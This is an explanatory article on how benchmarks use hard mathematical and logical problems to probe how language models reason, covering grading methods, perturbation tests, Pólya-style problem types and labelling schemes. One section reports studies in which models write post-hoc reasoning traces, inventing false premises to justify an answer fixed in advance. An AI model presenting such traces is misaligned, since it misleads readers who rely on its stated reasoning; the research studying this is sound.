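# Hard mathematical and logical problems as tests of reasoning in language models: benchmark design and problem types

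## What can a hard problem show about how a model reasons?

Most mathematical and logical tests of artificial intelligence count right answers. Some designers also want to learn how a system reasons, so they choose problems that seem to require a particular way of thinking, such as an analogy or a proof by contradiction, and check whether the system finds it or relies on something from its training.

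Language models are programs that learn patterns from very large amounts of text and produce new text one small piece at a time. Developers train many of them further on problems with checkable answers, rewarding the model for correct answers. Models with this extra training write out their working at length before answering. This working is called the *reasoning trace*, or chain of thought.

A benchmark is a set of test items and a rule for scoring a model's performance on them. This is roughly the definition in *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), which describes MathArena, a platform that continually tests new models on mathematics. In *final-answer grading*, a program compares the model's final number or expression with the correct one. This takes little effort and leaves little room for dispute, but a model can get credit without having solved the problem. *Proof grading* assesses the whole argument.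 Human experts do this most reliably, though they can grade only a limited number of proofs. A second language model can grade many more, but it has biases, including a preference for its own work. A proof checker such as Lean verifies every step mechanically and requires the model to write in a formal language.

The two kinds of grading can give different results because one false claim in the middle of a proof can make the whole proof unsound even if every later step is locally valid, as *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (2026) points out. *Right Is Not Enough* (2025) collects olympiad solutions with correct final answers but flawed reasoning. How common these are depends on the model. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) cites an earlier study in which answers were right about 16 percentage points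 more often than the reasoning behind them, and finds in its own tests that the gap is smaller for the best and largest models. Full proofs have also improved quickly. The best score on the USA Math Olympiad rose from just under 5% in 2025 to 98% in 2026, according to *Beyond Benchmarks*. Leading models therefore often give a right answer and a sound proof, but a reader still cannot tell where the proof came from.

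### Nine cubes, two solutions

The 2019 AMC 10A, an American school contest, included this problem. A child has 2 red, 3 blue and 4 green cubes, identical except for colour. How many different towers 8 cubes high can the child build, leaving one cube out?

One way to count the towers is by the colour of the missing cube. If it is red, the tower has 1 red, 3 blue and 4 green cubes, which can be ordered in 8!/(1!3!4!) = 280 ways. (8! is the number of ways to order eight distinct objects, and dividing by 3! and 4! avoids counting separately the orders that differ only by swapping cubes of the same colour.) If the missing cube is blue, there are 8!/(2!2!4!) = 420 towers, and if it is green, there are 8!/(2!3!3!) = 560. The total is 280 + 420 + 560 = 1260.

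The other solution uses the leftover cube to count all the towers at once, with no cases to add up. Putting that cube on top of the tower gives an arrangement of all nine cubes, and taking the top cube off any arrangement of nine gives a tower of eight. Each tower therefore matches exactly one arrangement (a bijection), so the number of towers is 9!/(2!3!4!) = 1260.

These are different *strategies*, meaning that different main ideas give the solutions their structure. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use this problem as an illustration in *Beyond Accuracy*. They distinguish strategies by the decisive move in the argument, so a change in the algebra or in the order of calculation does not make a new strategy. They asked models for several solutions to each problem. Gemini 3.1 Pro produced the bijection. GPT-5.4 gave a longer solution, which the coders classified as casework. It starts from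 all 3⁸ = 6561 ways to colour eight positions, subtracts those with too many cubes of some colour, and adds back the ones it has subtracted twice.

Every route ends at 1260 and all the arguments are valid, so neither final-answer grading nor proof grading can distinguish them. Someone has to read each solution and identify the idea behind it, as Yang and colleagues did for 80 contest problems that their four models answered with 95% to 100% accuracy.

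### Where a right answer can come from

Identifying the idea in a solution does not show how the solver found it. Researchers in mathematics education have long faced the same difficulty with pupils. Lithner (2012), in *Learning Mathematics by Creative or Imitative Reasoning*, distinguishes three kinds of reasoning. In *memorised* reasoning, the solver recalls an answer. In *algorithmic* reasoning, the solver recalls a procedure and applies it to the numbers given. In *creative* reasoning, the solver builds an argument that is new to them and can support it with reasons based on the mathematics rather than on how the task looks. Lithner remarks that one could fairly easily teach seven-year-olds to differentiate simple polynomials, and that they would then earn some points on an upper-secondary exam without knowing what a function is.

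A solver may also guess or use brute force. Lithner (2017), in *Principles for designing mathematical tasks that enhance imitative and creative reasoning*, thinks guessing alone almost never solves a task. *Creativity or Brute Force?* (Han, Xia and colleagues, 2025) defines brute force as an exhaustive search through possibilities until an answer turns up, often with code or with more computation than a person could manage.

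So a model that answers 1260 may have done any of five things:

- It recalled the answer. The problem and several worked solutions are on public websites, and a model's training data may well include them.
- It guessed. The contest is multiple choice with five options, so a blind guess there succeeds one time in five. A better guess might come from trying two or three small cases and trusting the pattern.
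- It reused a method, having learned that in problems like this one puts the leftover cube back and applies the formula, and did not check that the formula fits.
- It used brute force, listing all 6561 colourings and keeping the 1260 that stay within the supply of cubes.
- It selected a suitable strategy, noticing that a tower of eight fixes the colour of the one missing cube, and that the bijection therefore holds.

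### Why the trace does not settle the matter

One obvious remedy is to read the reasoning trace, although training that rewards right answers does not require the trace to be a valid derivation of them. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) tested whether correct answers came with valid traces. They used artificial grade-school word problems whose generator records every quantity and what it depends on, so a program can check a trace line by line. They trained small models from scratch on problems of up to 15 operations, using only valid traces, and then gave them longer problems. On the longest, with 23 operations, 31.6% of the correct answers came with invalid traces. More than half of those invalid traces had faultless syntax and arithmetic but computed something from the wrong quantities. A casual reader would easily miss this error because a step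 can use the wrong quantity and still give the right number, for example when two quantities both equal 21.

In a harsher version of the experiment, Puduppully and colleagues trained models on traces that belonged to other problems. These models still answered 82% of questions correctly within their training range, but never produced a valid trace. Most of the correct answers were on short problems, and accuracy fell to about 20% on problems with 15 operations. All these models are tiny by current standards, so the percentages are weak evidence of how a leading system would perform. But even for a leading system, a correct answer does not show that the trace before it is valid.

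*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) examines tasks on which a simple probe can read the final answer from a model's internal activity before the model starts writing its reasoning trace. When the experimenters pushed that activity towards a wrong answer, the model wrote a trace supporting that answer, either inventing false premises or stating true ones and drawing a conclusion that did not follow. Such after-the-fact reasoning is presumably rarer on problems where the answer depends on a long calculation, which is one argument for using hard problems.

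### What each explanation predicts

If neither the answer nor the trace settles how a model reasoned, a designer can change the problem and see where the model fails. The cubes problem, for example, can be changed in three ways.

The first variation changes the numbers to 3 red, 4 blue and 5 green cubes, with towers of height 11. One cube is still left over, so the bijection still works, and the answer is 12!/(3!4!5!) = 27,720.

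Another variant uses the original nine cubes but towers of height 7, which leaves two cubes over. When their colours differ, they can go back on top in either order, so one tower corresponds to two arrangements of all nine cubes and the bijection fails. Casework still works and gives 805 towers, from six possible leftover pairs: 35 for two reds, 105 for two blues, 210 for two greens, 105 for red and blue, 140 for red and green, and 210 for blue and green. A solver who puts the leftovers back and applies the old formula gets 1260 again.

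The final version has 20 red, 30 blue and 40 green cubes, with towers of height 89. The formula is as easy to write down as before, but a list of all the colourings would have about 3 × 10³⁹ entries.

| How the model got 1260 | New numbers | Two cubes left over | Very many cubes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalled the answer | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| Guessed blindly | Right only by luck | Right only by luck | Right only by luck |
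| Reused the bijection formula | Right | Wrong, probably 1260 | Right |
| Used brute force | Right | Right | Cannot finish |
| Selected a suitable strategy | Right | Right, after a change of strategy | Right |

A controlled change of this kind is a *perturbation*. A simple perturbation keeps the solution method valid and a hard one makes it fail, so the same change can be simple for one method and hard for another. Asking for height 7 is a hard perturbation for someone who used the bijection and a simple one for someone who used casework, and a model that had learned casework by rote would pass all three tests in the table. The designer therefore has to know which method to test for before choosing the change. Changing the numbers also often fails to detect an informed guess, because a pattern that a solver spotted in small cases and never proved will often still hold, and only asking for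 a proof exposes the guess.

Some of these signatures have turned up in experiments. *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness* (2025) removed the question from word problems and found that some models still gave the expected answers, with the same working as for the originals. The paper takes this as a sign of memorization and leaked test data. That is plausible, but a person might also guess the missing question, since the rest of a school word problem often makes it obvious. *MatheMagic* (2025), a benchmark that changes the rules of arithmetic and supplies examples of the new ones, gives clearer evidence of method reuse. Models kept using ordinary arithmetic, which guarantees a wrong answer on most of the items. The weaker models did so even after many examples.

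One wrong answer proves little, since a model can use the right method on the height-7 problem and still miss a case. The table describes tendencies across many pairs of original and changed problems.

### Little knowledge, one idea

Some problems are not worth changing. If a question depends on an obscure theorem, a model may fail because it lacks the theorem or because it lacks the idea, and the score does not distinguish between the two. Han and colleagues chose brainteasers because they wanted the difficulty to come from an insight rather than from advanced mathematics. Such puzzles can also often be solved by either a short argument or a long search, so a model's written solution gives some evidence of how it tends to solve problems. The cube problem is one such puzzle, since it needs only factorials and one observation.

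Ordinary teaching material is a poor source of problems that test reasoning. Lithner cites a study of textbooks from twelve countries in which pupils could solve 79% of the tasks by imitating a given procedure, and only 9% of the tasks required them to construct a method.

However, a model can easily memorize a puzzle's solution when it depends on one short idea, and the best puzzles circulate widely. Han and colleagues took their puzzles from a public website. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their contest problems and the standard solutions may have been in the models' training data, a problem known as *contamination*.

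Whether a problem is non-obvious depends partly on what the solver has already learned. Lithner gives the example of a child who has 3 pairs of trousers and 4 shirts and wants to know how many outfits they make. This may be a real problem for a nine-year-old, but it is routine multiplication for a child a few years older, or for a nine-year-old whose teacher has explained the method. Similarly, many olympiad tricks are routine for a model trained on decades of contest papers.

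### Reasoning and retrieval as a range

A solution can therefore be both reasoned and remembered, so it would be a mistake to sort solutions into one or the other. People who solve the cube problem use ways of counting arrangements that they have already learned. Lithner criticises rote learning, but he calls memorising facts and procedures a central part of mathematics and objects only when it crowds out the rest. *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) goes further, arguing that people often reason with rules they have merely learned to use, so a system that imitates such rules is reasoning in one sense of the word. It adds that without understanding, such a system remains brittle and open to errors of common sense.

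*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2026) uses the language model GPT-4o to score problems from a well-known benchmark between 0 and 1, where 1 means pure reasoning. A typical problem starts at 0.5. One that comes down to a single formula falls below 0.3, while one that requires separate cases, or an argument from a quantity that never changes, gains 0.2. The weakness of this scale is that it gives each problem one score, even though the features it measures depend on the solution. The cube problem takes three cases if solved by casework, but the bijection reduces it to a single formula after one change of view.

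Evidence from inside the models also points to a range between recall and reasoning. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025) reports that editing language models to weaken their memorisation of text made them worse at recalling facts and at arithmetic. Their performance on logical reasoning and on answering questions from a supplied passage stayed at around 100% of its original level. If that holds more widely, a single solution can draw on both recall and reasoning. A model might work out that the leftover cube belongs on top, then evaluate 9!/(2!3!4!) by something much closer to memory.

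## Which problem types do designers use, and where do they come from?

Most of the problem types go back to books that teach people how to solve problems. The most influential is George Pólya's *How to Solve It* (1945), which is built around questions a teacher can ask a student who is stuck, such as "Do you know a related problem?" and "Could you solve a part of the problem?" Its longest part is an alphabetical dictionary of *heuristics*, general moves that help in finding a solution. The dictionary has entries for four familiar problem types: analogy, induction, contradiction (as *reductio ad absurdum*) and decomposition.

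Pólya discussed the first two at greater length in *Induction and Analogy in Mathematics* (1954), the first volume of *Mathematics and Plausible Reasoning*. In the preface, which the website Cut the Knot reproduces, he writes that mathematicians secure their knowledge by *demonstrative* reasoning, meaning proof, but support their conjectures by *plausible* reasoning, which can turn out wrong.

Pólya's dictionary has no entry for the fifth type, the extremal argument, or for two related methods, invariants and the pigeonhole principle. All three are standard in olympiad training, and Arthur Engel's *Problem-Solving Strategies* (1998) and Paul Zeitz's *The Art and Craft of Problem Solving* (1999) present them as general methods. An extremal argument picks out the smallest, largest or otherwise most extreme object and uses the fact that no other object is more extreme. An invariant is a quantity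 that no permitted move can change. Suppose someone writes the numbers 1 to 10 on a board, then repeatedly replaces two of them with their difference. The total starts at 55, which is odd, and every move keeps it odd, so the last number left cannot be 0. The pigeonhole principle is that if there are more objects than boxes to put them in, some box must hold at least two. Among thirteen people, for example, at least two were born in the same month.

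These books differ in what they classify. Engel has chapters on strategies, such as the extremal principle and induction, alongside chapters on topics, such as number theory and geometry. Zeitz reserves the word "strategy" for broad advice on how to approach a problem and calls the extremal principle a "tactic". Recent work on language models varies in some of the same ways. *SHAPE of Thinking* (Song, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses eleven families of heuristics drawn partly from Pólya, while *Watson & Holmes* (Leelawat and Griffin, 2026) starts from the philosophers' division of reasoning into deduction, induction and abduction (inference to the best explanation).

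Pólya thought that remembering was not enough for a good idea, but that nobody could have one without recalling some relevant facts. For example, it took a mathematician as able as Archimedes to find the surface area of a sphere, but anyone who knows the result can work out the area of a sphere inside a given tetrahedron with moderate effort. Pólya wrote his list of questions partly to bring such facts to mind, yet the list now supplies the categories for tests designed to rule memory out.

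### Analogy

Pólya calls two things similar if they agree in some respect, and *analogous* if the relations among their parts agree. A rectangle is analogous to a box because each side of the rectangle is parallel to one other side and perpendicular to the rest, and the faces of the box are related in the same way.

Suppose a student has to find the long diagonal of a box, from one corner to the opposite one, and knows only plane geometry. The analogous problem is the diagonal of a rectangle, which Pythagoras's theorem solves. To use it, the student needs a right triangle inside the box. There is one whose sides are the height *c*, the diagonal *y* of the floor, and the unknown diagonal *x*. The floor is a rectangle with sides *a* and *b*, so

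y² = a² + b² and x² = y² + c²,

which gives x = √(a² + b² + c²). For a box measuring 3 by 4 by 12, the floor has a diagonal of 5 and the box a diagonal of 13.

The solver uses the rectangle twice here. Its result gives the length *y*, and its method, finding a right triangle and applying Pythagoras, gives *x*. Pólya treats these as different uses of an analogy and warns that in harder cases the simpler solution may not carry over unchanged, so the solver has to vary it until it does. Perturbation tests try to detect solvers that reuse a method by analogy without checking that it still applies.

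A student might also skip the triangle and guess the formula by adding c² under the root. The guess is right, but analogies of this kind sometimes fail. Any polygon can be cut into finitely many pieces and reassembled into any other polygon of the same area. Max Dehn proved around 1900 that this does not extend to solids. A regular tetrahedron cannot be turned into a cube of equal volume by making a finite number of flat cuts and reassembling the pieces.

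Noticing an analogy and using it are separate difficulties, and psychologists have studied whether people notice analogies that nobody has pointed out. In Pólya's imagined classroom, the students say nothing when the teacher first asks for a related problem, and they need half a dozen more hints to think of the triangle.

### Induction, in two senses

Pólya thought it unfortunate that *induction* and *mathematical induction* share a name, since the two procedures have little logical connection. Induction in the ordinary sense means discovering a general law from particular cases, while mathematical induction is a way of proving a law already stated.

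Adding up odd numbers shows both. The first few sums are

1 = 1, 1 + 3 = 4, 1 + 3 + 5 = 9, 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 = 16.

These are all squares, so we can reasonably guess that the first *n* odd numbers add up to n². This is induction in the ordinary sense, based so far on four cases.

To prove the law, suppose it holds for some number *n*. The next odd number is 2*n* + 1, and adding it to *n*² gives *n*² + 2*n* + 1, which equals (*n* + 1)². So if the law holds for *n*, it also holds for *n* + 1. It holds for 1, so it holds for 2, then 3, and so on.

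The proof is needed because a pattern can hold for many cases and then fail. The expression n² + n + 41 gives the primes 41, 43, 47, 53 and 61 for n = 0 to 4, and, as Cut the Knot's *A Formula for Primes* points out, it keeps giving primes up to n = 39. At n = 40 it gives 1681, which is 41 × 41. The failure is easy to see in advance if the expression is written as 40 × 41 + 41, but somebody who only computes values will find forty primes first. An attempt at induction would have given reason for doubt much earlier, because knowing that one value is prime gives no way to show that the next one is.

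Even a true guess may be useless for a proof if it is too vague. In Pólya's example, 1 + 8 + 27 + 64 = 100, so the first four cubes add up to a square. Other cases suggest that the first *n* cubes always do. This is correct, but it is hard to prove by passing from *n* to *n* + 1, because the solver doesn't know which square the next cube is added to. The numbers being squared are 1, 3, 6, 10 and 15, which grow by 2, 3, 4 and 5, so a sharper guess is that the sum equals (1 + 2 + … + n)², or (n(n + 1)/2)². The step from *n* to *n* + 1 is then routine algebra. The stronger theorem is easier to prove, which Pólya calls the inventor's paradox. A problem that calls for mathematical induction may therefore be hard because the solver has to find the right guess, even when the induction itself is short.

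### Contradiction

To prove a statement by contradiction, one assumes it is false and derives something impossible. The standard example is the proof that √2 is not a fraction.

Suppose √2 is rational, so that it equals a fraction p/q where *p* and *q* have no common factor. Squaring gives p² = 2q², so p² is even. The square of an odd number is odd, so *p* must be even, say p = 2r. Substituting gives 4r² = 2q², or q² = 2r², and by the same reasoning *q* is even too. Then *p* and *q* share the factor 2, which is a contradiction, so √2 is irrational.

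Pólya distinguishes two steps that usually occur together in such arguments. *Reductio ad absurdum* shows that an assumption is false by drawing an absurd consequence from it. *Indirect proof* establishes a statement by showing that its opposite is false. He recommends both for finding proofs but is less keen on them for presenting proofs, because the reader has to keep a false assumption in mind throughout, and every step can be correct even though the situation it describes cannot exist.

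### Decomposition

Decomposition means breaking a problem into easier parts and then combining the results. Pólya's entry is called "Decomposing and recombining", and recombining matters as much as decomposing.

Straight lines from one corner of a convex polygon (one with no dents) to every corner not next to it cut a polygon with *n* sides into *n* − 2 triangles. The angles of each triangle add up to 180°. The triangles' corners all lie at corners of the polygon, so their angles together make up the polygon's angles, which total (*n* − 2) × 180°. A hexagon splits into four triangles, so its angles total 720°.

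The recombination is trivial here only because of a good choice of cuts. Joining a point inside the polygon to every corner instead produces *n* triangles, whose angles total n × 180°. That total includes the angles around the interior point, which add up to 360° and do not belong to the polygon. Subtracting them gives the same answer as before, but a solver can decompose the problem correctly and still get the wrong answer by forgetting this step.

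The casework solution to the cubes problem is also a decomposition, with one part for each colour of the missing cube. Pólya advises against going into more detail than necessary, because a solver with too many parts can lose sight of the main point. But he admits that nobody can say beforehand which details will matter.

### The extremal argument

In 1893 James Joseph Sylvester asked whether, for any finite set of points in the plane that do not all lie on one line, there must be a line that passes through exactly two of them. Tibor Gallai proved in the 1940s that there must, and the result is now called the Sylvester–Gallai theorem. Leroy Kelly later found a much shorter proof, which has become the textbook example of the extremal principle.

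Kelly considers every line through at least two of the points and measures its distance from each point of the set that is not on the line. There are finitely many such distances, so one is the smallest. Let *L* and *P* be the line and point that give this distance. Kelly claims that *L* passes through exactly two points of the set.

Suppose instead that *L* contains at least three of the points. Let *F* be the place on *L* closest to *P*, so that PF is perpendicular to *L*. At least two of the points on *L* lie on the same side of *F* (one of them may be *F* itself). Call the nearer one *A* and the farther one *B*. The line through *P* and *B* passes through two points of the set and does not contain *A*, so the distance from *A* to this line is one of the distances measured at the start. But it is smaller than PF. For instance, if *P* is 3 units above *F*, and *A* and *B* are 1 and 4 units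 from *F*, the distance from *A* to PB is 1.8. This contradicts the choice of PF as the smallest distance, so *L* contains only two of the points.

Most of the difficulty is in thinking to use distance, because the theorem mentions only points and lines, and the question can be answered yes or no without measuring anything. Once a solver decides to take the smallest distance, the rest requires only a sketch and a comparison of lengths.

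The proof also needs the set to be finite, since an infinite set of distances may have no smallest member. Without that condition the theorem is false. For example, if the set consists of all points with whole-number coordinates, every line through two of them passes through infinitely many. Deleting "finite" is therefore a hard perturbation of the problem, though it changes only one word.

### One proof, several labels

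The five types overlap. One example is the theorem that every whole number above 1 is a product of primes, counting a prime as a product of one. To prove it, suppose there are exceptions, and let *n* be the smallest. Then *n* is not prime, so it equals *a* × *b* for two smaller numbers above 1. Both are products of primes, because *n* is the smallest exception. Multiplying those products shows that *n* is also a product of primes, which is a contradiction.

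This is a proof by *minimal counterexample*. It is extremal because it picks the smallest exception, and it is a proof by contradiction because it assumes that an exception exists. It is also inductive, and one can rewrite it as an ordinary induction without changing the idea, by assuming the theorem for all numbers below *n* and deducing it for *n*. One could even call it decomposition, since it splits *n* into factors.

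The earlier examples have the same ambiguity. A fraction in lowest terms is the one with the smallest denominator, so the proof that √2 is irrational also uses an extremal choice. Kelly's proof is also a proof by contradiction. The angle formula can also be proved by induction, because cutting one triangle off a polygon leaves a polygon with one fewer side. Pólya uses the diagonal of the box as an example of both analogy and decomposition.

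Some labels no longer apply once a solver simplifies the proof. Pólya asks for a set of numbers that uses each of the digits 0 to 9 exactly once and adds up to 100. To prove by contradiction that no such set exists, suppose that one does, and let *t* be the sum of its tens digits. All ten digits add up to 45, so the units digits add up to 45 − t, and the total is 10t + (45 − t) = 100. That gives t = 55/9, which is not a whole number. The proof also works without the false assumption, because the left-hand side equals 9(t + 5). Any set of one- and two-digit numbers that uses each digit once therefore has a total divisible by 9, which 100 is not. An olympiad coach would probably classify this second version as an invariant argument.

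Analogy and guessing from cases are even harder to see in a finished solution. The calculation for the box applies Pythagoras' theorem twice and need not show that the solver first thought of a rectangle. Likewise, the inductive proof about odd numbers is complete without the four sums that suggested it. These two types are ways of finding an argument, while contradiction, mathematical induction and the extremal argument are ways of structuring one. Graders can check a proof for its structure, but the proof may contain no evidence of how the solver found it.

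As with the cubes problem, a label describes one solution the designer has in mind, and a solver who finds a different one has not failed.

### Are the types too broad?

In *Mathematical Problem Solving* (1985), Alan Schoenfeld, a mathematician who turned to studying how students learn, argued that Pólya's heuristics are too broad to show a solver what to do. Each names a family of more specific methods. People who already know those methods can recognise the name, but others cannot work out from the name alone how to begin. Pólya was aware of the problem and joked about a principle "so perfectly general that no particular application of it is possible", a line quoted at the start of the Dundee mathematics notes *Heuristics*.

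Ian Stewart's foreword to the Penguin edition of *How to Solve It* gives the example of "look at special cases", which is sound advice for many problems, though the useful cases differ. For a sum of *n* terms, they are n = 1, 2, 3 and so on. For a question about divisibility, the first few numbers seldom help, and primes or numbers with few factors may be better. Stewart reports that olympiad coaches saw their students improve through talent and a great deal of practice, not by following Pólya's heuristics. Early AI programmers could not get computers to use the heuristics, though Stewart adds that the heuristics worked quite well inside a richer system of machine inference.

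A solver who replaces a dozen broad heuristics with several hundred specific ones has to choose among them. Schoenfeld's answer was that solvers need more than heuristics. TECFA's *Mathematical Problem Solving (A. Schoenfeld)*, a summary of his theory, lists four requirements: resources (mathematical facts and procedures), heuristics, control (decisions about when to use which of these), and beliefs about what mathematics is like. Stewart quotes Schoenfeld's later conclusion that much of a competent solver's skill is monitoring the work and noticing when an approach is getting nowhere.

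The objection concerns advice, which benchmark designers are not giving. "Extremal argument" describes Kelly's proof accurately, even though the label would not have helped anyone find it. But the objection affects how to interpret a model's failure. A model that fails the Sylvester–Gallai problem may never have thought of an extreme case, may have chosen the wrong quantity to minimise, such as the distance between two points, or may have chosen correctly and then dropped the idea too soon. Only the first is a failure to find the labelled strategy.

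Some recent evidence suggests that control matters for models too. Song and colleagues trained language models to choose a heuristic before each major step and explain why it applied. Across three models, average accuracy was up to 7 percentage points higher than after similar training that asked only for a plan. The experiment does not separate the benefit of naming a heuristic from that of justifying the choice, so it only partly supports Schoenfeld's view.

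### How people sort problems

The types are so broad and overlap so much that they may not correspond to anything in a solver's mind. Psychologists have studied this question by asking people to sort problems, and the best-known study used physics. In *Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices*, Chi, Feltovich and Glaser (1981) recruited eight advanced doctoral students as experts and eight undergraduates who had just finished a semester of mechanics. Each person received 24 textbook problems on cards and grouped them by how they would solve them. The participants had no pencil or paper, so they had to sort the problems without working them out.

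The experts and novices made about the same number of piles, 8.4 and 8.6 on average, but sorted the problems differently. All eight novices put together two problems about rotating discs, and seven put together two about blocks on a slope. The experts sorted by the physical law behind the solution. Six of the eight put together two problems that conservation of energy solves, though they looked nothing alike, and six put together another two that need Newton's second law. Of the 20 distinct categories that came up more than once within a group, only five appeared in both groups. The experts also took longer, 45 seconds per problem against 30, which suggests that identifying the underlying law took some effort even for them.

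In that study, problems with the same objects might also have differed in other ways. Chi and colleagues therefore wrote 20 new problems in which they varied the objects and the laws separately. Two of the problems differed only in the final question but needed different laws. A novice sorted the problems entirely by appearance. Even his "Conservation of Energy" pile consisted of two problems worded in terms of energy but solved by conservation of momentum. A fourth-year undergraduate sorted by physical law but split the laws up by object, with separate piles for spring problems. A physics professor agreed with the researchers' classification on all but one problem. These are individual cases, so they illustrate the pattern more than they measure it. The design is still useful to benchmark designers because the two problems that differ only in the final question amount to a hard perturbation.

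Experts and novices differ in many ways besides training, including talent. To avoid this problem, Schoenfeld and Herrmann (1982), in *Problem Perception and Knowledge Structure in Expert and Novice Mathematical Problem Solvers*, tested the same students before and after a month-long intensive course in mathematical problem solving. The students sorted mathematics problems by similarity, and the researchers compared their groups with those of experts, who sorted by the principle or method that solves a problem. Before the course, the students mostly grouped problems by the words and objects in them. Afterwards, their groups were closer to the experts'. So people can learn to see problem types fairly quickly. However, the students may have partly learned which similarities their teacher cared about, since a sorting task does not show whether they could also use the methods.

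Later work makes the contrast between experts and novices less sharp. Wolf, Dougherty and Kortemeyer report in *Differentiating expert and novice cognitive structures* that attempts to repeat the physics study often fail, because whether experts and novices differ depends heavily on the choice of problems. In *Categorization of Mechanics Problems by Students in Large Introductory Physics Courses*, Mason and Singh tested three introductory classes, partly with problems from the original study, and got results that differed from the original ones. In *The relation between problem categorization and problem solving among experts and novices*, Hardiman, Dufresne and Mestre found that experts relied mainly on the underlying principles but made clearly worse judgments when problems looked alike on the surface.

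The same thing can happen to a designer who sorts problems by reading the statements. In the second physics experiment, a graduate student disagreed with the researchers on four of the 20 problems, while a professor disagreed on one. The professor was more experienced, but he had also spent a lot of time beforehand thinking about how he would solve each problem.

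## How is a problem assigned to a type?

Benchmark designers must decide how much to think about solving a problem before they label it. Some choose a type first and look for problems that fit it. Others wait for a solution and label it as a whole or step by step.

### Starting from the skill

*GAUSS* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) starts from a list of twelve skills, such as intuition, logical reasoning and creativity. It divides most of them into sub-skills, each with a design principle for choosing its problems. Problems for checking whether a result is plausible should be hard to calculate directly but easy to test with an extreme case. Problems for interpreting a question should cause hasty solvers to make mistakes.

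One sub-skill is the use of problem-solving strategies. The seven listed are analogy, mathematical induction, contradiction, working backwards, substitution, the extremal principle and decomposition. The most effective solution to a problem of this type should depend on recognising and applying a specific strategy. The designer therefore has to compare possible solutions before assigning the problem, though a solver can still use a less effective one.

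The sample problems show how hard this principle is to follow. One, tagged "contradiction", is to find where to sit at a round table with five plates to get the most cake. With so few places, a solver could presumably go through the possibilities without making a false assumption. Another problem, which has no tag, is to count the cells where a path on a 99 × 99 grid can end if it starts in a corner, moves between cells that share a side, and visits every cell once. A natural start is to colour the grid like a chessboard. The path changes colour at each of its 9,800 moves, so it ends on the colour it started on, which leaves at most 4,900 cells. This is a colouring argument, which none of the seven strategies covers.

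Sorting by skill also separates problems that share a strategy. A puzzle about fish that eat one another has the tag "induction" but comes under the sub-skill of writing clear proofs. A problem that tells the solver to look for a pattern in small cases, which is induction in the ordinary sense, comes under generalization.

A model's score on a sub-skill is the percentage of that sub-skill's problems it solves. No sub-skill has more than four problems, and many have only one, so a model can only score 0 or 100 on those. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the set is still small. GPT-5, a model from 2025, failed all four strategy problems and scored 0. Zhang and colleagues conclude that it lacks strategy selection, but four failures, which may have had other causes, are weak evidence for this.

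### Reading the label off a solution

*CombiGraph-Vis* (2025) presents 1,135 problems from Iran's national informatics olympiad, each labeled by technique. A language model receives each problem with its worked solution and chooses labels from a list of 89 techniques, grouped under 13 topics. It may choose only techniques that appear in the steps of the solution, even if others would have worked, and it must cite the step where each one appears. It marks exactly one technique as primary. Ideas missing from the list go under "OTHER".

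Anyone can check a label based on a step in the reference solution by looking at that step. But a model that solves the problem another way still gets credit under the reference technique. A high score on problems labelled "double counting" therefore shows that the model can solve problems whose reference solutions use double counting, but not that the model used it.

The list also mixes topics with strategies, much as Engel's chapters do. Its techniques include Euler's formula for planar graphs and the pigeonhole principle. Invariants appear under four of the 13 topics: combinatorics, algorithms, puzzles and general proof strategies. When two labels fit, the labelling model should choose the one that the solution names or relies on most, but this rule helps little when the same technique is listed several times. To find out how well a model handles invariants, a researcher would have to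 collect the problems from all four topics. Proof by minimal counterexample also fits several types, but the list places it under induction by convention.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason with Insight for Informal Theorem Proving*, also used a language model to label finished proofs, about 100,000 of them, as training material for other models. They treat a proof as routine reasoning interrupted by a few *core techniques*, on average 3.6 per proof. There are three kinds:

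- A *construction* introduces a new object, such as a sequence defined step by step.
- A *theorem call* uses a known result.
- A *transformation* restates the problem in another framework, for instance by moving a question about whole numbers into topology.

These classes describe what a technique does in the proof, and very different strategies can share a class. For example, the pigeonhole principle and Pythagoras's theorem would both count as theorem calls.

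Wang and colleagues argue that models struggle with core techniques. The idea is plausible, but their evidence is a single proof written by a small model, Qwen2.5-14B, in which the model's uncertainty about the next word jumped where it introduced a technique. Their labels also involve some hindsight, because the labelling model reads the proof before it picks out the techniques and explains them as an expert might on first seeing the problem. Its explanations are reasonable accounts of how someone could have found the proof.

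Designers can label failures in a similar way. *ComBench* (2026), for example, has an error category for proofs that miss the central idea, such as an invariant or an extremal choice.

### Labelling each step of a trace

Song and colleagues label the model's own reasoning trace. Their scheme, SHAPE, divides the trace into *content units*, each of which is the longest unbroken stretch of text that can be read as a particular heuristic move. A unit can be a few words or several sentences long. A new one starts when the model changes its immediate goal, for example by turning from calculation to checking.

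Each unit gets one or more labels from eleven families of heuristics: changing the representation, reinterpreting an object, introducing notation or auxiliary objects, classifying or rephrasing the problem, simplifying it temporarily, splitting it into cases or subproblems, arguing by contradiction, using analogies or related theorems, exploring examples and symmetry, working backward, and checking. Routine calculation and other steps without a heuristic get separate labels, which do not count towards the totals.

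These families only partly match the problem types. Contradiction has its own family, but mathematical induction, invariants and the extremal argument do not. Analogy shares a family with the use of any outside theorem or formula, so a high count in that family may include few analogies. Decomposition falls under two families because breaking a goal into sub-goals counts as rephrasing the problem.

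A unit can have several labels because one passage can serve several purposes. In one trace, a model worked out a method for counting the numbers *n* for which the greatest common divisor of *n* and 28 is 2, then tested it on the numbers from 3 to 9, where only 6 qualifies. The human annotators disagreed about whether the test was exploring examples, checking a result or simplifying the problem. After discussion, they kept all three labels.

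To compare traces of different lengths, Song and colleagues calculate what share of the labels each family has. If *H*ₜ is the set of families assigned to unit *t*, the share of family *h* is

u(h) = Σₜ 1[h ∈ Hₜ] / Σₜ |Hₜ|.

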